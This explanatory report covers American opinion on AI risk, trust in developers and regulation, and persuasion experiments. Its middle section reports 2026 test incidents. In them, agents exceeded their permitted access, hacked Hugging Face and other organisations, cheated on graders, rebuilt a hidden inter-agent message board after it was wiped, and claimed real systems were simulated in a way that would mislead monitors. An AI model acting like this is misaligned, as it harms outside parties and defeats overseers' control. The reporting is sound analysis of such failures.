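Pew's overall figure has been flat since 2023 because concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 but fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a similar change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

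Job prospects are an obvious explanation for young people's worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation, who have mostly retired. But their objections go beyond work. Generation Z opposed, by 69% to 24%, letting the military use AI to select targets, while the oldest generation narrowly supported it. It is less clear why people aged 50 to 64 became calmer. In 2024 they were more likely than the under-30s to expect AI to reduce jobs, and in 2026 they were about as likely, so they still expect disruption.

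People who feel well informed about AI are more worried about it. Half of the Americans who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. This suggests that fear of AI isn't simply fear of the unknown, though people may also read about AI because it already worries them. People who use AI often are more optimistic. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among Americans as a whole. The survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who dislike it avoid using it.

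Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that Americans were more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In the 2019 survey by Google and Ipsos, Indians and Nigerians already expressed far less worry than Americans did. The repeated questions in this section were all asked in the United States, so worry may have jumped less in other countries after ChatGPT's release, or not at all.

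## Do people trust developers to keep AI safe?

People who trust developers to keep AI under control usually make one of two arguments. The control argument is that AI does only what its makers program it to do, or that someone can always switch it off. The developer-competence argument is that sensible engineers will test it first.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, though people often treat them as one. An AI that did something nobody had programmed it to do might still be easy to switch off. Engineers could test a system carefully, find a problem and release it anyway because a rival was about to release its own.

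### "It only does what it's programmed to do"

Yann LeCun has made the best case that people will decide what AI does. In Scientific American, he and Anthony Zador left it to people to set AI's goals. Four years later, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he explained how engineers might do so. They would hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce output that broke its guardrails. LeCun thought writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

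Developers train today's leading models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and developers may discover only later what they have rewarded. LeCun knew that these models don't work the way he described. He called large language models an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines, and admitted that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent one. He was describing how engineers could build AI in future, so his argument doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT only does what it's programmed to do.

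A hard-wired goal can also go wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quoted Stuart Russell's mathematical version of this objection. Suppose the world has *n* features that a system can change, but its goal includes only *k* of them. The system will often push the others to extremes if that helps with the *k*. For example, a system programmed to run a factory as cheaply as possible might follow its programming exactly and still dump all the waste in a river, because the goal covers wages and energy but not fish.

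Steven Pinker argued in Popular Science that such stories are self-refuting because they describe an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He said that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument at the Munk Debate, but a system can understand what people want and still do something else. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then noted that the attack would help it solve its task.

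### "You can always switch it off"

Pinker's example of an AI that could be switched off was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. Pinker wrote that without human cooperation, even a power-hungry AI would be a brain in a vat. If it designed a faster chip, making one would still take a factory, energy and materials from all over the world. His answer to the idea of a malevolent computer that nobody could turn off was "Don't build one." LeCun made a similar argument to the BBC in June 2023, according to Digital Trends. He said that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised a system was unsafe would not build it.

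They are right that software needs hardware and that people can cut the power. One objection is that copies may exist elsewhere. LeCun's employer, Meta, gave its models away, and no single switch can turn off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Another is that people may depend on the system. If a hospital relies on an AI system to schedule operations and order drugs, switching it off could kill patients, so the staff may hesitate even when they suspect a fault.

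People also have to notice the danger and agree that it is serious, and OpenAI failed at this in 2026. That July, its agents (AI models that carry out many steps without a person directing each one) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

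| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After the store breaks down, a security team begins repairs that wipe the message board |
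| 8 July | Agents have rebuilt the board and are back on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in |

OpenAI stopped the runs and isolated the model 22 days after its staff looked at a warning and let the evaluation continue. By then the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and had read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The company did not report any attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown, but an agent trying to avoid one might have used that access to hide.

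OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. That should speed up responses, but it does nothing about copies that other people run. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

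### "They'll test it first"

Pinker wrote that engineers develop AI in steps, like any other technology, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety. He argued that a disaster would require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic" that they gave it control of the universe without checking how it worked. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. Pinker used the remark to describe what AI researchers already do, but Russell, who has spent years warning about AI, presumably meant it as a standard for them to meet.

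LeCun had long argued that only foolish engineers would build AI without safeguards. In 2023 he compared developing AI to building the first transatlantic jets, saying nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested one. He expected AI to become safe the way airliners did, through decades of careful engineering.

TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Those deaths make LeCun's analogy less reassuring, though they don't refute it. Engineers could learn from each crash because it harmed relatively few people. The same method would be much riskier with a system whose first serious failure could affect everyone.

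Critics usually object that competition rewards companies that rush. If a company spends six extra months on tests, it may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the staff of both would prefer to wait. Pinker and LeCun also assumed that tests would reveal the important problems and that testing was itself safe. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions because they happened during tests.

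### What went wrong in the tests

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' computers for answers. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which could not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the program did no such check.

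OpenAI found that its training had accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. In one case, an agent told to recreate a program broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI also found that it had not used protections it already had. It later estimated that the instructions and software around the ordinary ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in such a test. Its monitoring system, as upgraded after the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

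The missing protections suggest carelessness more than ignorance, since OpenAI knew how to use them. The accidental rewards raise more doubt about developers' competence, because careful engineers could make that mistake without noticing. The agents broke in because they were trying to pass a test, so the break-in doesn't show that they were seeking power for its own sake. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the break-in doesn't show how its released products behave.

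OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. The company paused some training of its latest models, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold and moved staff to safety work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also argued that no single company working in secret would make AI safe.

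OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. An outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

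One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

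This is the most direct evidence against Pinker's claim about testing. Anthropic tested its models before release but admitted that the tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning but found none. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims that everything was simulated would have misled the monitor too.

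In the company's defence, it found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two of the company's newer models. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on good behaviour alone.

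Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Anthropic argued that careful decisions by one company can't remove the pressure to race, and called for a slowdown that companies coordinate and outsiders can verify.

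The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to its competence, because a company that never looked for incidents would have none to disclose. Anthropic found its fourth case because it kept looking, and eventually searched about 481 million records. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem isn't limited to one careless laboratory.

### Can't or won't?

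People who distrust a developer may think it is unable to make AI safe or unwilling to. A company that lacks the ability needs more time and better research, but an unwilling one needs a reason to behave differently, because it might not use the research. Three employees who spoke out in autumn 2026 described different mixtures of inability and unwillingness.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, not fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they think a competitor will go faster if they stop. This argument is mainly about motive, but it doesn't depend on anyone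 having bad intentions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

The following month, David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He argued in an Atlantic essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that the company relied on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as AI became more capable. Robinson thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who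 led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His complaint is about both motive and competence, because a company in a hurry may never develop the skills it needs to keep AI safe.

The companies disagreed. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's risks and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. The dispute is over whether these existing tests and policies are good enough, and the summer's incidents give some reason to doubt that they are.

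Employees who resign in protest know things that outsiders don't, but they aren't typical of their colleagues. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic. Giving up that money makes it less likely that he was advertising the company, but it doesn't make his forecast correct. People who stay have interests too. LeCun acknowledged to TIME in 2023 that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent, but said that from the inside he saw better motives than critics imagined.

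The complaint about motive also predates these events. When Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Similar complaints two years apart are better evidence of a lasting problem than one resignation would be, but they don't show how many employees agree.

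### What the public thinks of AI companies

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some, while 74% had little (29%) or none at all (45%).

Quinnipiac compared some of its other results with those from March but gave no earlier figure for trust, so the poll can't show whether trust has fallen. It also came out three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when distrust may have been unusually high.

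Other polls measure something slightly different from trust in developers. Three-quarters of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that month that AI firms were not doing enough, which is a complaint about effort. Most people in the poll described by Ortutay and Sanders thought AI was developing too fast, but someone could think that about a company they considered honest and skilful. Questions about "trust in AI" may be about its answers rather than the companies that make it, as when researchers surveyed 43 pupils at an American summer camp and most called AI "somewhat" accurate and trustworthy (Klein, 2025, *Inside Middle Schoolers’ Take on AI*).

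*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) distinguishes trust in how well a technology performs from trust in the purposes of the people developing it. Its survey of 1,330 Americans in May 2024 measured trust in science, not in companies. The paper also describes a 2023 study that asked whether scientists and technology companies would act responsibly in developing AI. In that study, people who trusted the scientists were more likely to support AI's development. The question was mostly about developers' purposes, since a developer can act responsibly and still build AI that performs badly.

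Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate doubts about competence from doubts about motive. A respondent with no trust in AI executives might think they are greedy, incompetent or both. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor of business analytics, interpreted the results as a sign that Americans doubt AI's advances are in their interests, which is a doubt about motive. That is plausible, but the question didn't mention safety, and it was about leaders, not the engineers who run the tests. A pollster could separate the two doubts by asking whether AI companies could keep a very powerful system under control if they tried, and whether they would delay a profitable product to make it safer.

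### Did people ever rely on this reassurance?

Few people seem ever to have relied on the argument that competent developers will keep AI safe. The evidence fits this better than it fits Americans losing trust they once had in developers. The argument's best-known advocates were a psychologist and an AI scientist employed by Facebook. Even before ChatGPT, a British respondent called AI's developers "maniacs". Few of the people who told Rethink Priorities why they rejected the extinction statement mentioned control, and most who did mention it didn't seem to be relying on developers.

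However, people can rely on something without mentioning it. Airline passengers rarely say they feel safe because they trust the engineers, but most would be frightened if they stopped trusting them. Some people who never worried about AI may have assumed that somebody competent was in charge, and a survey asking why they weren't worried could have missed this. The evidence therefore shows only that people seldom gave trust in developers as a reason for not worrying.

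Quinnipiac's totals don't show whether trust in developers is why some people aren't concerned about AI. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 25% were not, while 74% distrusted AI leaders and 24% trusted them. Since 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned and distrustful. But the 24% who trusted AI leaders could be almost exactly the people who weren't concerned, or an entirely different group. If they were mostly the same people, reassurance from developers would still matter to about a quarter of the country. If not, those who weren't concerned must have had some other reason, such as thinking that AI is too weak to threaten anyone.

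## Do people expect regulation to keep AI safe?

Someone who distrusts every AI company can still feel safe if they trust the government to restrain those companies. People who hold this view usually argue that governments brought in rules for cars and medicines, so they will do the same for AI. But people who are frightened of AI also talk about regulation, because they think the rules are missing, so a mention of regulation in a letter or survey answer doesn't by itself show whether the writer is calm or alarmed.

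People who find regulation reassuring and people who demand it both assume that good rules would make AI safer, but they disagree about whether governments will write them in time. Only the first group has to believe that officials will notice the danger early, resist pressure to ignore it and write rules that companies can't evade.

### Comfort and complaint

People have called for AI regulation since the current debate began. Elon Musk called for regulatory oversight in the same October 2014 talk in which he compared AI to a demon. Oren Etzioni, by contrast, found the prospect of limits reassuring, because he expected early warning signs of human-level AI to leave ample time to agree on those limits.

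In 2023, one American who rejected the extinction statement said they were not worried "as long as AI is being regulated". Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so this condition was mostly unmet. If the respondent had known this, they might have demanded regulation without changing their mind about AI.

By autumn 2026 ordinary Americans were telling reporters that AI lacked rules. Maliyka Muhammad, a 46-year-old New Yorker, said that "we unleashed the beast" and now had to rein it in, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare lessons, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted.

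The reassurances that autumn came mainly from powerful people. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg described several layers of audits and controls when he was at the White House to sign a safety agreement, and stressed that the public needed confidence in the technology. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had in effect asked people to trust the government without any rules, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

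### Did the demand replace the reassurance?

Public figures increasingly called for rules after 2023. Hawking and his co-authors had asked for research, whereas the 2023 pause letter called on governments to step in. By September 2026, Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were all calling for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

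It is much less clear that ordinary people changed their views. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and 82% agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. Most Americans therefore wanted some kind of control more than four years before ChatGPT. But this doesn't show whether they were worried, because someone can agree that AI needs careful management and also expect that it will be carefully managed.

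Later surveys separate the two better because they ask whether the government is doing enough. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, for the Pew Research Center, that in 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people who used AI many times a month, 63% said too little.

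The 22% figure is probably the best available estimate of how many Americans could find existing regulation reassuring, though some of these respondents may think AI needs little regulation. The share was 26% in February and March, when 65% said "too little". Changes this small could easily be chance. Most Americans therefore wanted more regulation by 2024 at the latest, but no survey shows that they had previously believed rules would come in time. Few people seem to have expressed that belief in any year.

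### Wanting rules from a government people don't trust

Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans had low to moderate trust in the institutions that might manage AI, including government bodies. Pollsters have since found little confidence, although the figures depend on the question asked.

In three surveys, between 31% and 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, put trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Greeks had the least trust in their own country in that survey, at 22%, so the two rankings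 must rest on different surveys. Fathom (2025), an American organisation that works on AI governance, interviewed 2,036 people in late summer 2025 and found that 35% trusted the federal government to govern AI well, while 50% trusted technology companies.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026, when Pew repeated the question. Confidence moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats.

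| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. The 2025 survey already showed Republicans trusting the government more than Democrats did, by 54% to 36%. Americans seem to have been judging who was in charge as much as whether officials can regulate AI. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI than other people did. People whose trust depends on the party in power can lose it after an election, even if no law on AI has changed.

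Many of the people who want more regulation doubt that the government can provide it. Around February 2026, 65% of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and 67% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least 32% of Americans held both opinions. Experts weren't much more hopeful, as 53% of the AI experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed in 2024 also lacked confidence in the government.

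Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI better. In the Associated Press poll of 24–28 September 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were split between them. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stewart described politicians in both parties as "just sitting there" and didn't expect the Democrats to do a better job.

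### China, innovation and the big companies

The most prominent argument against AI regulation in the United States is that it would let China overtake the country. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended against regulating AI because rules would impede American dominance, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). In September 2026 Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

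The argument against regulation based on competition with China requires that rules would slow American companies substantially, that China would not slow down too, and that falling behind would be worse than the danger the rules reduce. All three claims depend on the rules in question. An outside audit might take weeks, while a ban on training larger models could last for years, so the argument is much stronger against a long pause by one country than against an audit.

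China's statements don't make clear whether Beijing would accept limits on AI. The day before Trump's posts, the Chinese minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered national security, which suggests Beijing might have reasons to accept limits. But RTL Today adds that Chen feared foreign powers would use AI against China, and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", so he may want China to develop it faster.

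In response to the China argument, Altman said that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. By asking the government to help with international coordination, he conceded that one country acting alone would have a problem, and proposed an agreement as the solution. Stewart objected on moral grounds, saying she didn't see why Americans should be less humane about AI because another country was building it too. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control.

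Americans care about competition with China, but not as much as they care about control. Slightly under half of respondents in the Associated Press poll said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, with Republicans more likely to say so than Democrats. When Annenberg asked a related question in early 2026, only 5% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China over the next ten years, the lowest positive share for any of 13 subjects, while 43% expected a negative effect and 30% weren't sure. It is hard to know what the 43% meant. Some may have expected China to win, which would be a reason to accept Trump's argument, and others may have expected the rivalry to become more dangerous.

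A second objection is that rules slow innovation. Palm and colleagues describe a conflict between the precautionary principle, that developers should wait until they are reasonably convinced something is safe, and an "innovation principle" of as little regulation as possible. The objection is strongest in medicine, because rules that delayed a cure would delay what people most want from AI. Annenberg found that 57% of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. It was the only one of the 13 subjects on which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

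Supporters of regulation usually reply that rules can be selective. A government could require safety tests for the few most powerful general systems and leave a program that reads X-rays to the existing medical regulators. The tests could still delay a cure, since one of those powerful systems might be the one that finds it.

When voters have to choose, most put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In a Fox News poll, 80% said regulation should put protecting public interests first, and 19% said promoting innovation. But forcing a choice understates support for innovation. In the Associated Press poll, where people could call several goals important, about half said that promoting innovation was highly important.

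The third objection is that large companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023, and a version of it returned in September 2026. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. If customers can get a good model for free, companies that sell models have a reason to want the free ones restricted.

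The worry that regulation favors large companies is reasonable, because a thousand pages of safety paperwork would take up a far larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but a small developer could still release a dangerous model. A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

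Trump's own argument contradicts the claim that the big AI companies support regulation because it would entrench them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies can't be supporting them to protect their profits.

Annenberg's survey had no question about whether regulation protects large firms. But only 8% of respondents thought the government had done too much, which suggests that the argument that it does hasn't persuaded many people to oppose regulation. Americans who distrust AI companies may well see the companies' power as a reason for stricter rules.

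### From "hoax" to accord

In autumn 2026 the US government changed its reassurances about AI without changing its policy on regulation. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but dropped the idea after opposition from both parties, the trade publication GovTech reported. By September 2026 Congress appeared deadlocked on AI regulation.

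On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. On Monday Trump answered with six social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, and described opponents of AI as traitors. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

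Trump's two reassurances, that the danger of AI is a hoax and that a strong president can guard against it, are inconsistent. If the danger is a hoax, neither a strong president nor a law is needed. Yet ABC News reports that he also credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company can do harm and that somebody has to stop it. Relying on a president also has a weakness, since voters or term limits will eventually replace him.

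Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a safety accord at the White House. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord included independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord created no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

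An independent audit is still better than a company's word. Anthropic has admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and an outsider with no product to launch might have taken them more seriously. But under a voluntary accord, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can ignore them or leave the accord. The public therefore has to rely partly on the companies' good faith, although 59% of Americans had told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. It is unknown whether the accord reassured anyone, since the interviews for the Associated Press poll published on 8 October ended the day before the signing.

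In about two weeks, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to signing an accord meant to guard against it. That was a real concession to people who were worried. But no law had changed, and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time. People such as Stewart had complained that nobody was regulating the companies, and most of that complaint still applied.

### Does a binding law reassure Europeans?

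The European Union has had a binding law, the AI Act, since 2024, though its requirements take effect in stages. Europeans trust their regulators somewhat more than Americans trust theirs. In the nine member countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 54% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 44% of Americans trusted the United States to do so. About as many Americans (43%) trusted the EU.

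The EU's AI law doesn't seem to be the main reason people trust the EU to regulate AI. It applies in every member country, yet about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU on AI, compared with only about four in ten Greeks and Italians. People's general opinion of the EU made a larger difference. Among Poles, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. India had no comparable law, yet 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in the survey.

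Pew asked people whether they trusted regulators, but not whether the law had made them less worried. People who trusted regulators did tend to be less worried about AI. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Confidence in the rules may have made some of the excited Greeks less worried, or people who already liked AI may have found it easier to trust its regulator.

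## Do arguments about AI risk change minds?

Polls seldom show whether an argument changed people's minds, but experiments can, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In the experiments on AI risk so far, a short warning usually made people rate AI as slightly more dangerous when asked a few minutes later. Its effect on the policies they supported was smaller or unclear, and researchers seldom checked whether any change lasted.

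### The argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

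In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments printed under each argument had lowered the estimates, so it removed them for the main poll. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

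The first result comes from only 40 people, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. Whether they saw any depended on which poll they took. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters because warnings in real life usually get a reply. At the Munk Debate, where the audience heard both sides, support for the motion also fell slightly.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People may change their estimate because they have forgotten their first answer or because they guess what the researcher wants. Both can happen after reading the control too, so an argument's effect is only the change beyond what the control produces.

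How compelling people found an argument was a poor guide to whether it persuaded them. The music argument had the third-highest rating of the eleven, but ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of AI risk. The average ratings were also close together, all between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The poll was also too small to rank the arguments. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument. At the overall rates, nine of the 45 would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, a difference of two. Chance alone would typically shift that difference by about four in either direction. Even the overall result, in which roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, is not conclusive. If each of those people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would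 occur about 7% of the time.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because people use it so often in public. A reader suggested a good explanation. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as an example, but their own initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A typical participant who deferred to the experts would therefore have lowered their estimate. If that happened, the argument persuaded people that the risk was lower, which is the opposite of what its users intend.

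### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hanna and Bender argued in 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took the same view, objecting to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this is true of individual readers, we would expect people who have just read about extinction to care less about biased software or misinformation.

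Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific between February and June 2024, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

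The table shows how far the existential headlines moved the average answer.

| Belief | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
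| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

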